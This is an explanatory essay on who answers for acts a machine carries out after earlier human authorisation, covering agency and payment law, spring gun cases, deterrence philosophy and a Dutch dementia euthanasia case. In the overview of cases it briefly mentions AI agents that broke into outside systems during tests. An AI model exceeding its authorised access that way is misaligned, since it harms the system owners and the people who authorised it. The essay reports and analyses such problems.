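# Responsibility for actions an automated system takes under earlier human authorisation

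## What it means to authorise an act that a machine performs later

Machines often act on instructions that a person gave earlier. A bank's computer pays a standing order every month. An implanted defibrillator may deliver a shock years after the patient agreed to the operation, and a soldier may lay a mine that later explodes under someone the soldier never saw. In each case a person authorised an act, by permitting or ordering it, and a machine performed it later without anyone deciding at the time.

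AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email and payment systems, have widened the range of such acts. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who writes that these agents now transact and publish without human approval at the time of the act, sometimes with no identifiable person in a position of responsibility. Rajagopalan contrasts them with older non-human legal persons, such as the corporation and the Hindu idol, which have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace.

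### A payment set up on Monday

A manager is the sole owner of a business, so the money and the legal duties are the manager's own. On Monday the manager tells a software agent to pay a supplier $10,000 on Friday, and on Friday morning the agent pays with nobody watching. The manager is the authoriser, and the moment of payment is the execution. The authorisation has a narrow scope because it covers one payee, one amount and one day. An instruction to pay all supplier invoices every Friday, whatever the amount, would be a standing authorisation with a far wider scope.

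The payment raises three questions. The first is validity, or whether Monday's authorisation still holds when the agent pays. The second is endorsement, or whether the manager approves of the payment, judged by what the manager wants at a stated time. The third is responsibility, or who answers for the result. These questions are easy to answer in an ordinary week but become difficult when something changes between Monday and Friday.

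Suppose first that the facts change, and on Wednesday the police begin to suspect the supplier of fraud. The manager still wants to pay honest suppliers on time, as on Monday, but this payment no longer serves that aim. The nearest legal guide is the law on human agents, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out for the United States. An agent has authority only if, when acting (here, on Friday), the agent reasonably believes that the principal (the person for whom the agent acts) wishes the act. Authority also ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A human bookkeeper who had read about the investigation could not simply go ahead with the payment, but a program with no access to the news would make it.

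Now suppose that the supplier is honest, but on Wednesday the manager decides to keep the cash for a new van. This is a preference change, because the manager wants something different without having learned anything new about the supplier. Even a very able bookkeeper could not have worked it out from Monday's instruction, so the manager has to tell someone. Under the Restatement, revocation, which means withdrawing an authorisation before execution, takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Banks work under a similar rule. Under New York's commercial code, as given in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a cancellation works only if it reaches the bank early enough for the bank to have a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order. Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, a change of mind is not enough to cancel it. The payment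 must have been unauthorised or based on a mistake, such as a duplicate order, and even then the bank must agree or a rule of the transfer system must allow the cancellation.

The manager may also die on Wednesday, or lose mental capacity. Under the Restatement, an individual principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. Loss of capacity has the same effect once the agent knows that the loss is permanent or that a court has found it, unless a written document keeps the authority alive through incapacity. New York's rule on payment orders likewise depends on what the bank knows. Its rule on cheques goes further by letting a bank that knows of the death still pay, for ten days afterwards, cheques drawn on or before the date of death, unless someone with a claim on the account orders it to stop. Under California's Civil Code, a good-faith dealing with an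 agent binds the principal's heirs if the other party did not know of the death. These rules all protect people who relied on the instruction, and the losses caused by late news fall mostly on the authoriser's side.

Finally, the agent itself may change. On Wednesday the vendor replaces the model inside the software with a new version, or an intruder alters its settings. The manager is alive and of the same mind, and the supplier is honest, but the program that pays on Friday is no longer quite the one that the manager instructed. Older law offers less guidance here. The closest rule in the Restatement is that an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. This rule fits poorly because the old version of the software did not appoint the new one, which the vendor installed.

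In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from a digital-identity standards group, Bucci, Caballero and Karp compare these problems to a familiar software flaw in which a program checks a permission and relies on it later, when it may have lapsed. They want systems to track whether the person behind an authorisation can still redirect or revoke it when the act occurs. They say a full check would also have to cover the agent's condition, but they leave that aside as an unsolved technical problem.

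The answers on validity, endorsement and responsibility can differ. If the manager decides to keep the cash but forgets to cancel the order, it is as valid on Friday as it was on Monday, but the manager no longer endorses it. Conversely, if the supplier adds a delivery charge and the agent pays $10,400, the payment falls outside the authorised scope, but the manager may still be happy with it. Endorsement can also change over time. The manager may oppose the payment on Friday and be glad of it a week later, when the next delivery arrives on time. If the manager has died, there are only past wishes to consider.

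Responsibility does not simply follow from the other two. If the manager dies on Wednesday and the bank, not having heard, pays on Friday, the estate loses money although nobody did anything wrong. A manager who hears of the suspected fraud on Thursday and doesn't bother to cancel seems open to blame even if the supplier turns out to be honest and nobody loses money.

### Consent, promise, command and delegation

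People authorise things in several ways, and some are easier to take back than others. Consent releases another person from a duty. A homeowner who lets a neighbour cross the lawn gives up, for the time being, the right to keep the neighbour off it. A promise creates a duty by giving the other person a right that the promiser must honour. The philosopher Tom Dougherty observes in *Fickle Consent* that people can ordinarily withdraw consent whenever they like, and the present refusal defeats the earlier agreement, but they cannot cancel a promise just by saying so. Dougherty makes an exception for consent given in binding contracts, since some of these, such as certain leases, fix it for a set period.

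The manager may also have promised the supplier on Monday that the money would arrive on Friday. Cancelling the instruction would then stop the payment but would not release the manager from the promise, so the manager would owe the supplier an explanation and perhaps damages. But that promise was made to the supplier, and it does not authorise the software to make the payment after the instruction has been cancelled.

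A command, unlike consent, creates a duty to act. The neighbour who has permission to cross the lawn may stay at home, but a bookkeeper whose manager orders a payment has to make it. Under the Restatement, agents have a general duty to follow their principal's lawful instructions. The person who gives a command can normally withdraw it while there is still time, and seems more clearly the author of the result than someone who merely allowed it.

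A person who delegates to an agent hands over some of the choices. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees to do so. The principal can revoke the authority by telling the agent, even after agreeing not to, with narrow exceptions such as a power that secures a debt. Dougherty similarly concludes in ethics that someone who withdraws consent after promising not to has broken a promise, but others must still respect the refusal.

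"Pay this supplier $10,000 on Friday" is close to a command, while "Keep our suppliers happy" is a loose delegation. The difference matters more with AI than with older software because systems built by machine learning can reach a goal without explicit instructions for getting there (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, 2023). The more the system works out for itself, the harder it is to argue that the authoriser decided on the particular act.

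The law of agency can cover software only to a limited extent, because the agent in the Restatement is a person who agrees to act and forms reasonable beliefs about what the principal wants. Porter and colleagues note that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system. When a rule depends on what the agent knew, a court therefore has to look for a person or firm whose knowledge counts, perhaps the manager or the vendor. The court also needs a rule of attribution, which treats the system's act as that of a particular person or organisation.

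### Causing, being to blame, explaining and paying

Suppose the supplier was a fraud and the $10,000 is gone. Asking who is responsible could mean several things, which Porter and colleagues distinguish using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility is the most general. They suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The manager's instruction, the vendor's code and the bank's transfer are all causes by this test, but that does not establish fault. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as checking new suppliers. Legal liability means that someone can be punished or required to pay compensation. Moral responsibility concerns whether the act was a person's own doing and whether that person deserves blame for it.

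Having to explain an action is different from being to blame for it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a duty, in some circumstances, to explain one's actions when others ask. The people who ask need not be accusing anyone. A manager who took every sensible precaution may still owe the staff an account of why nobody looks at payments on a Friday. Software can make this duty hard to meet, as in the paper's example of a doctor who uses an AI system and cannot tell the patient the reasons for the diagnosis.

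The law can require someone to pay compensation even if they are not to blame. A negligence claim, the ordinary route to compensation in common-law countries, does require fault. The victim must show that the other party breached a duty of care and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. But manufacturers can be strictly liable for defective products, and an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them.

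Philosophers usually require both control and knowledge for blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes control as whether the person acted freely, and knowledge as whether they were aware of the right things. It lists four plausible candidates for those things: what the person is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it.

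Delay and absence make both conditions harder to meet. The manager does nothing on Friday morning and may be on a plane. Any control the manager had came from giving the instruction on Monday and being able to cancel it before Friday. On Monday the manager knew that a payment would go out and that there was a choice, but did not know the consequence, because no suspicion of fraud yet existed. The manager had the most control before the suspicion arose, and may have had none left by the time it did.

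How much delay excuses an authoriser depends on a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Some philosophers hold that a person is to blame for a consequence only if they believed that exactly that kind of event could follow. Others hold that a more general belief, that someone might come to harm, is enough. Few authorisers can foresee the particular thing that will go wrong four days later, let alone four years later, but many can foresee that a machine acting unwatched might do some damage. Delay therefore excuses a great deal on the stricter view and much less on the looser one.

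Blame can also rest on an earlier choice, which philosophers call tracing. If the manager switched off the fraud alerts on Monday because they were annoying, that choice caused the manager's ignorance on Friday, and most philosophers would not accept the ignorance as a full excuse. Even then, on a demanding view, the manager is to blame for switching off the alerts only if the manager understood at the time what was wrong with it. If no earlier choice was culpable, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems fitting although no person meets the conditions for it.

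### In, on and out of the loop

One common response to these problems is to keep a person involved when the machine acts. Much of the usual vocabulary comes from weapons policy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Defense Department classifies autonomous weapons more by the human operator's role than by the sophistication of the technology. A human is out of the loop when the weapon, once active, can choose and attack targets without further intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) describes two other arrangements. With a human on the loop, an operator can monitor the weapon and halt an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

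The Friday payment could follow any of these patterns. The agent might prepare the payment and wait for the manager to approve it, or it might warn the manager and pay an hour later unless the manager objects. In the original example, it pays without doing either.

The military usage, however, counts "fire and forget" weapons as in the loop because an operator selects the target before launch. By that standard the manager was in the loop too, having picked the supplier on Monday. But everything that could upset the payment happened between that choice and the payment itself, so for delayed acts it is more useful to reserve "in the loop" for a person who must approve each act just before it happens. Being on the loop is also weaker than it may sound. A manager with an hour to object has control only if the warning arrives, and knowledge only if the warning contains enough information to judge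 the payment.

### The nine cases

In nine cases from law, medicine, war, transport and software, as with the Friday payment, someone gives an instruction or a permission, time passes, and the act follows without a fresh decision by that person. The cases differ in what changes in the meantime and in who bears the consequences. The spring gun, a firearm that an intruder sets off by touching a wire, is a useful starting point because it has virtually no judgement, so any puzzle it raises must come from the owner's absence and the harm to a stranger. Implanted defibrillators and AI assistants raise questions about the authoriser, whose health or wishes may change while the device carries on as before. Automated trading, weapons and self-driving cars are included mainly for the disputes over who is bound, who is to blame and who pays. The two most recent cases involve AI agents that act on stored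 approvals and agents that broke into outside systems during tests, and the main difficulty there is the scope of the authorisation.

Advance directives are included for comparison, as the one case in which a doctor or nurse, not a machine, carries out the earlier instruction. In these documents, people set out which medical treatment they want, or refuse, if they later lose the capacity to decide. Unlike a spring gun, a doctor can notice that the patient seems content, hesitate and ask the family. If the doctor still does not know whether to obey the document or the patient as they are now, the difficulty comes from the passage of time and the change in the person, and better machines would not remove it.

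## Spring guns set to fire in the owner's absence

In 1957 Bertha Briney inherited farmland in Iowa with an old house on it. The house then stood empty, and over the next ten years intruders broke the windows and took household goods, although she and her husband Edward boarded it up and posted "no trespass" signs. On 11 June 1967 the couple fixed a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the knob of the bedroom door, so that opening the door would fire it. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the barrel to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. They put up no warning about the gun, and nobody could see it from outside.

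Five weeks later a gas station attendant named Katko climbed in through a porch window with a friend, looking for old bottles and fruit jars. When he started to open the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his lower right leg. He spent 40 days in hospital and about a year in a cast, and the leg healed shorter than before. Katko pleaded guilty to a minor theft and was fined $50. He sued the Brineys, who lived several miles away, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). According to CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a law casebook that reprints the opinion, the couple had to sell 80 of their 120 acres to pay.

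The court relied on the American Law Institute's summary of the law of torts, the civil wrongs for which people can sue. Under that summary, owners may use force likely to kill or seriously injure an intruder only if the intrusion threatens death or serious harm to someone living in or using the place. They also may not do through a mechanical device what they could not do in person, even if they post a notice. The Brineys lost because they had arranged to use too much force, even though Katko was the sort of person they had set the gun for.

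Justice Larson dissented. Edward Briney had testified that he "did not intend to injure anyone", and both owners said they wanted to scare intruders away. Larson thought a jury should have decided whether they meant to shoot someone, and that they should be liable only for negligence if they did not. The dispute is partly about what the Brineys authorised. A human guard whose employers wanted to frighten thieves could have fired into the ceiling. The Brineys' gun was wired and angled so that it could fire only at the legs of whoever opened the door, so their private purpose seems a poor guide to what they had authorised.

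### The pistol in the garage

In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California considered a criminal charge on similar facts. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo. In May 1970, after some tools were stolen and he later saw signs that someone had tried to force the garage lock, he mounted a loaded .22 pistol facing the garage doors and wired it to fire if one of them opened several inches. Two days later, while he was out, two boys aged 16 and 15 came to the house. Neither carried a gun or a knife. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the bullet hit him in the face. He later testified that he had gone there for musical equipment to sell because he owed a friend money, but was not sure he would have stolen anything.

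A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the trial court put him on probation. On appeal he argued that he could lawfully have shot Stephen if he had been at home, because Stephen was attempting a burglary, and that he was therefore entitled to do so indirectly.

### If the owner had been present

Ceballos relied on an old test under which owners may do by device whatever they would have been allowed to do in person. This is the converse of the Iowa rule, which bars owners from doing by device what they would not be allowed to do in person.

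English judges had once been even more generous to landowners, holding in *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820) that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue after accidentally stepping on a wire. According to the California court, the decision caused such protest that a statute overturned it seven years later. The statute made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to cause grievous bodily injury, but exempted guns protecting a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) reports that Parliament later repealed the statute, then substantially re-enacted it in 1861.

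In the Connecticut case of *State v. Moore* (1863), the state prosecuted James Moore, a blacksmith, for creating a nuisance. After burglars entered his shop, Moore left loaded guns there at night with strings tied to the triggers, and he told the public about them. The guns hurt nobody, but they alarmed travellers on the road outside. Moore won because the jury had not found that shot could reach and injure anyone on the road. The court also considered whether he could have justified killing a burglar, although it said the case did not require an answer.

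Judge Butler thought the English judges had been wrong to let a warning make the difference. "What a man may not do directly, he may not do indirectly," he wrote. If a thief's conduct would not justify the owner in shooting him, the owner is not justified just because the thief knew of the gun and pulled the string himself. But Connecticut law treated breaking into a shop at night to steal as burglary and allowed killing to prevent burglary, so Moore could have justified the guns if they had killed a burglar.

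The California court found the same exception in decisions from Alabama, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Missouri, Ohio and Texas, among others. It included *Katko* because the trial judge in that case had told the jury that a spring gun would be justified against a trespasser who was committing a violent felony or endangering life.

A later edition of the American Law Institute's summary, which the California court quotes, adds a restriction, so even the old test made absent owners bear the risk of being wrong about who would enter. An owner who is present may be excused for shooting on a reasonable but mistaken belief that an intruder is dangerous, but an owner who sets a device escapes liability only if the intruder really was dangerous or had come to commit certain serious crimes.

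### Luck and the chance to hold fire

The California court refused to apply the old test in criminal law, whatever its merits in claims for damages. One reason, which the court quoted from a comment on the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal statute for American states, was that under the test "liability depends upon fortuitous results". Suppose that two owners rig identical pistols on the same day, and a murderer opens one door while a firefighter opens the other. Under the old test the first owner has committed no crime and the second may have committed a serious one, although both did the same thing with the same knowledge. Owners also cannot use the test as a guide when they set a gun, because its result depends on who turns up later.

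Refusing the excuse does not remove luck entirely. It is hard to imagine anyone prosecuting Ceballos for assault if the boys had stayed away. A ban on setting the gun works better, because the owner breaks the law as soon as the gun is set, whoever comes. The English statute was a ban of this kind, and California's Fish and Game Code also prohibited setting trap guns, although it may have been meant only for hunting. Iowa Code's *Defense of property* (2009) allows reasonable force against criminal interference with property, but it does not authorise a spring gun or trap left "unattended and unsupervised" for that purpose.

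The court's other reason was that an owner who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". The judges had in mind children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. They added that Ceballos would have lost even under the old test. Only the two boys were on the premises, so the burglary did not threaten anyone's life. If Ceballos had been there, he would probably have had the chance to see that he was facing an unarmed teenager.

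This second reason applies to more than guns. Whether someone may use deadly force depends on facts at the moment of firing, such as who is at the door and whether anyone is in danger. When Ceballos wired the pistol, he knew only that somebody had tampered with his lock. He had to use a crude test, whether the door had opened several inches, in place of the judgement he would have made at the time. Bohlen and Burns point out that an owner on the spot can tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose how much force to use and give a warning first, and that a spring gun can do none of these.

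The same difficulty arises whenever a machine acts with no human present and the right to perform the act depends on facts that people cannot know when they authorise it. Unless the authoriser builds a check into the machine or stays close enough to intervene, they risk it doing something they had no right to do. It may also do something they would not have wanted. Ceballos wanted to protect his belongings, but he might not have chosen to shoot a 16-year-old in the face to do so.

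A spring gun cannot distinguish between visitors, but how much this matters depends on the harm it can do. A barbed wire fence cannot distinguish between them either, yet Bohlen and Burns found no English or American case holding an owner liable to a trespasser hurt by one. They thought the courts were right to allow such fences, because the injuries are usually slight and people can see the wire or know that it is common. The case against spring guns therefore rests on the combination of a crude trigger with death or serious injury, which also helps to explain the legal limits on land mines.

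A person who is present can decide not to shoot, but may shoot anyway. In an earlier California case, *Nakashima v. Takase*, a café owner who suspected a burglary hid inside after dark and shot a burglar without warning, and the court held the killing justified. The judges in *Ceballos* distinguished the case partly because the café owner had been on the premises.

Better machines could also weaken the objection. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) discusses *Katko* as a precedent for robot guards. A robot that could recognise a child, shout a warning and use only mild force would have most of the discretion that Bohlen and Burns found missing. It is harder to build in mercy, which may lead an owner not to shoot even when the law would allow it.

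### The Doomsday Machine

The strongest philosophical defence of automatic harm assumes that the problem of discretion has been solved. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander (1980) imagines a satellite that detects every crime and determines the offender's state of mind. It uses a ray to kill anyone who knew the act was a crime and had no excuse, even if the crime was deliberate overparking. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime.

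Most people would call this excessive, so Alexander turns to more everyday cases. A burglar telephones a householder to say that he will visit that evening, that he has a bad heart, and that a long search for the valuables could kill him. The householder hides them on the top shelf of a closet, goes out, and comes home to find the burglar dead. In another case, a man writes to a castle owner that he will try to break in, that he cannot swim, and that the owner will be to blame for his death unless the moat is drained. Alexander expects few readers to think that the householder or the castle owner has a duty to make the crime safe.

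Alexander then adds crocodiles, vicious dogs and spring guns, somehow set up so that they don't threaten anyone who is unaware of them, mistaken or excused. He argues that in each case, as with the satellite, someone who knows of the danger and has no right to go on does so anyway. He finds no relevant difference in the chance of escape, since a moat that one intruder in three could swim would be no more objectionable. Delay does not seem to matter either. When he replaced the crocodiles with snakes whose venom takes a year to kill, the people he asked saw no moral change.

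Alexander concludes that preventing crime is separate from giving criminals what they deserve, and that it has only two governing principles. The person harmed must have had no right to do what they did, and must have had adequate notice of the threat. If both conditions hold, the harm need not be proportionate to the wrong, or even the least harm that would prevent it. In his example, a sheriff who wants 500 trespassing sunbathers off the courthouse lawn may put a machine gun on the roof, tell them that it will start firing in five minutes, and leave.

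The argument rests on a view of autonomy in which competent adults may give away or gamble away what they would otherwise deserve. A trespasser who stays on the lawn after the warning has made a very bad bet, but Alexander regards it as a fair one.

None of this helps the Brineys, who gave no notice of the gun, and no ordinary spring gun could spare people who had an excuse. Alexander mainly disputes the rule, accepted by the Iowa and Connecticut courts, that a warning does not create a right to use deadly force. The philosopher Alan Goldman similarly objects that warning people you will assault them for saying anything you believe false would not justify the assault. Alexander replies that these speakers have done nothing wrongful, so the example fails his first condition. That is a fair answer, but Goldman also denies that a society may cut off thieves' hands because it has warned them.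 Theft is wrongful, and here Alexander says only that Goldman has asserted the need for proportion without proving it.

Alexander seems to bear at least as much of the burden. The burglar brought his weak heart with him, while the sheriff creates a new danger whose only use is to threaten and kill, so someone could consistently accept the first case and reject the second. The moat is harder to classify because the owner keeps it for protection, and a reader who allows it has to explain why crocodiles are different. But Alexander's evidence that people see no difference comes from informal polls, for which he gives no figures. Farrell identifies the gap in the reasoning in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, first presented in 1987. It is not obvious how warning someone of a harm bears on whether inflicting it is justifiable once they ignore the warning.

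### Threats that nobody can take back

One possible connection is deterrence. Offenders may reasonably expect people to shrink from imposing a very harsh penalty, and so discount the threat. If nobody can cancel the penalty, offenders cannot count on mercy. Alexander notes that a threat that deterred everyone would harm no one, and he compares the case to nuclear deterrence. On one account, leaders who want the best consequences must program themselves or others to retaliate regardless of the consequences.

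An irrevocable threat can deter only people who know about it. Bohlen and Burns point out that an unusual device does not deter anyone without notice, and that an owner who deliberately withholds notice seems to want, at least in part, to injure somebody. The Brineys' hidden shotgun could not have deterred its first victim. Irrevocability also prevents the authoriser from correcting a mistake. Alexander's satellite avoids this problem only because he stipulates that it never makes mistakes.

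Even a well-publicised threat has to be carried out against those it fails to deter. Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, considers rules that implicitly threaten burglars by letting householders use deadly force against intruders. Prevention does not seem to justify killing an intruder who poses no physical danger, and ordinary self-defence already justifies killing one who does. The rule's deterrent value therefore does not, on its own, explain why the householder may shoot.

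Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, tries to justify punishment by first justifying the threat of it. People have a right to protect themselves, including by attaching a penalty to a wrong and warning others about it. Suppose machines impose the penalties and nobody can stop them once they are switched on. If switching them on violates nobody's rights, there is no later human act that could violate the offender's rights. Quinn then argues that a threat carried out by people is morally equivalent, so courts and prisons do not violate an offender's rights if the original threat did not.

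This nearly reverses the reasoning in *Ceballos*. For Quinn, the justification is complete when the threat is made, while the California court wanted someone to be able to reconsider at the moment of harm. Quinn aims to account for punishments that people already find justified, and need not accept death for overparking. But critics have asked whether a theory built on self-protection can rule out such a penalty. In *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, Cogley (2017) reports the philosopher David Boonin's charge that such theories justify disproportionate punishment and even punishment of the innocent, and argues that a suitable version can avoid both.

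### The owner with a whistle

Alexander himself offers a good test of these views. A castle owner comes home to find crocodiles in the moat attacking a trespasser who had been warned. The owner has a whistle that will call them off, and the question is whether the owner must blow it.

If an owner who could stop the attack with a whistle has no duty to do so, Alexander says, our whole idea of excessive punishment is in doubt. If the owner does have that duty, we have "a great incentive for building a Doomsday Machine", because a machine has no whistle. He leaves the question open but gives two reasons why control might matter. An owner who can stop the attack decides whether the trespasser dies, and so cannot treat the death as the outcome of a gamble. Trespassers may also expect an owner with a whistle to use it, in which case they underestimated the risk and the gamble was not fair.

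It is hard to believe that the owner may stand and watch when the trespasser is no longer a threat and blowing the whistle would save a life. But if the owner must blow it, then notice and wrongdoing do not together justify the death, at least while somebody can prevent it. Alexander's defence of harsh judges then fails, because a judge can always prevent the harm. His defence of machines is also weakened. An owner who throws the whistle away, knowing that it would otherwise be wrong not to use it, has chosen in advance to be unable to do what is right. By the principle of tracing, the owner would have to answer for that choice.

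Quinn's argument can pass this test only if it limits which threats are permissible. Quinn could say that death was never a permissible threat against a mere trespasser, so the owner has no right to carry it out. If the moat instead contained only a net that held intruders until morning, an owner who came home and could open it with a whistle would not seem to do anything terrible by leaving a warned burglar there overnight. This suggests that making a fair threat may sometimes justify carrying it out, but it does not support inflicting harm out of all proportion to the wrong.

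If the owner lets the crocodiles finish, the trespasser's death might keep others out of the moat. Quinn holds that the right of self-protection does not justify punishing someone solely to deter others, because this would wrongly use the person as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, objects that individuals can appeal to the same right to justify punishing someone as a means of deterring others from crime, and that they or state officials can also do so to vindicate other people's right to protection. If Otsuka is correct, a follower of Quinn cannot reject the owner's appeal to deterrence merely because it uses the trespasser as a means. The owner would still have to show that anyone could rightly threaten being eaten by crocodiles as a penalty for trespass.

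## Advance directives written before dementia or mental illness

An advance directive mainly affects the person who wrote it, unlike a spring gun, which injures a stranger who never agreed to it. A doctor with discretion carries out the directive, not a machine, so we can examine separately from the problems of automation whether an old instruction stays valid once illness has changed the person who gave it.

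### A euthanasia request in a Dutch nursing home

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor performs it and meets certain legal requirements. Among other things, the patient's request must be voluntary and well considered, and the suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement. Since 2002, a written request has been able to replace a spoken one if the patient wrote it while able to judge their own interests and can no longer express their will.

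In October 2012 a Dutch woman learned that she had Alzheimer's disease, and soon afterwards she signed a written request for euthanasia. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, report that the woman was determined to avoid the fate of her mother, who had spent twelve years in a nursing home. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, compares the two versions of her dementia clause. In the first, she asked for euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and when she could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right for such", and wrote that it should happen "at my request" once her quality of life had become poor enough.

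Over the following year she told her family doctor several times that she would want euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home, but she never asked for it immediately. At home she often said that she wanted to die, adding "but not now". In January 2016 the family doctor judged that she could no longer decide about euthanasia. She moved into a nursing home shortly afterwards, and her husband asked the doctor there to act on the document.

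In the nursing home, the woman gave conflicting signs about whether she wanted to die. She cried, roamed the corridors day and night, hammered on doors until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die. But another doctor found her cheerful, and when the nursing home doctor asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times with something like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet". The nursing home doctor consulted the family, the staff, the former family doctor and two independent doctors. Both independent doctors agreed that the case met the legal requirements.

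On 22 April 2016 the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee with her family's knowledge but not her own. Nobody had told her that she was about to die. She pulled back when the doctor inserted a drip. During the injection that followed, she woke and tried to sit up, and her family held her down while the doctor gave her the rest of the dose.

### What the courts made of the document

Dutch doctors must report every case of euthanasia, and a regional committee reviews it. In this case the committee found the document ambiguous, because the woman might have wanted euthanasia on entering a nursing home, or only if she asked for it herself. Because death is irreversible, the committee thought the doctor should have acted cautiously, and should also have stopped when the woman moved.

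A disciplinary board then reprimanded the doctor, who had said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said no. The board held that people with dementia can still refuse euthanasia. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning, partly because the doctor had investigated so thoroughly. It still thought she should at least have tried to discuss her plan with the patient.

Prosecutors brought the first criminal case under the 2002 law. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2019), they accepted that the doctor had acted with the best intentions and asked for a guilty verdict without punishment. In September 2019 the District Court in The Hague cleared the doctor. It held that she had no duty to check the request with a patient who could not understand the question. It also rejected the interpretation that the patient wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the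 moment herself, because the document would then have been only an announcement of a later request and had no meaning.

This last argument seems overstated. The Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport's letter to parliament, *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2020), notes that an earlier document can support or clarify a request from a patient who can still make one, so an announcement would have had some use. The court had better reason to rely on the woman's conversations with her doctors, husband and daughter. But nobody had found out why she added "at my request", and by 2016 she could no longer explain it.

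The Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the decision on 21 April 2020. It ruled that a written request must specifically ask for death in a situation where advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing their will. Doctors should consider the circumstances as well as the wording when they interpret the request. The patient must also be suffering unbearably, which is possible even without a physical illness besides the dementia. There is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one. A doctor who expects irrational or unpredictable behaviour may give medication beforehand.

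The court also overturned the disciplinary decision, because the appeal board had wrongly left no room for interpreting the document. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that the earlier decisions still applied to the doctor and the other people involved, because the court's top legal officer had brought both appeals only to clarify the law.

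The hardest part of the ruling concerns patients who contradict their own documents. According to the ministers' letter, the words of a patient who lacks capacity do not count as revocation. They can show, however, that the patient is not in the situation described in the document or is not suffering unbearably, and in either case the doctor may not proceed. A contented resident who says that she likes living in the home has not withdrawn her request, but the doctor may not act on it. A revocation would settle the matter, whereas these words are evidence that the doctor has to interpret. The woman in The Hague said both that she wanted to die and that it was not yet bad enough, so the outcome depended heavily on the doctor's interpretation.

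Buijsen criticises the court for relying only on parliamentary records from about twenty years earlier. The statute's literal wording covers patients who can no longer express their will, which might mean only those in a deep coma. The judges also did not mention human rights law, although European judges have held that states must protect vulnerable people from deaths they have not freely chosen. Buijsen accepts that the court's interpretation may be right but thinks the court failed to show this.

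The review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) have since revised their guidance. Their *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018* lets a doctor treat a written directive as the request that the law requires once the patient can no longer express their will because of dementia, loss of language or reduced consciousness. A new edition of the full code followed in 2022. Prosecutors also decided that, with some exceptions, they would not bring charges when the only dispute is how carefully the doctor carried out the procedure.

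Such cases remain rare, and doctors may refuse any request. In 2019, only two of 6,361 reported cases of euthanasia involved advanced dementia and a written request. The committees again described the number as extremely small in their report on 2020 (Eerste Kamer, 2021).

### Why a refusal now usually defeats consent given earlier

If the woman had still been able to decide about euthanasia, a single "not now" would have been enough, whatever she had signed. This seems obvious but is hard to explain, because having second thoughts does not release people from a promise. Dougherty uses everyday cases to examine the problem. In one, Alfred arranges for a friend to pierce his ear, but loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment and says no. He always does this and regrets it later, so the friend knows he will say afterwards that the piercing would have been fine. The friend must still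 not pierce his ear.

Dougherty's rule is that, outside binding contracts, others must respect a person's well-formed present refusal, even if the person gave well-formed consent earlier or will give it later. The person's earlier consent cannot outweigh this duty, though other considerations can. For example, someone running from a violent mob may cross a lawn against the owner's wishes.

A refusal is well-formed if the person is in a suitable state of mind when making it. In Homer's story, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without going to his death. If the song drives him mad, his pleas for release are not well-formed and the sailors may ignore them. Dougherty finds it plausible that the same holds for a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, overcome by pain and fear, begs the surgeon to stop. Many refusals made in severe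 dementia would presumably not be well-formed either, so the rule alone does not show that the Dutch doctor acted wrongly.

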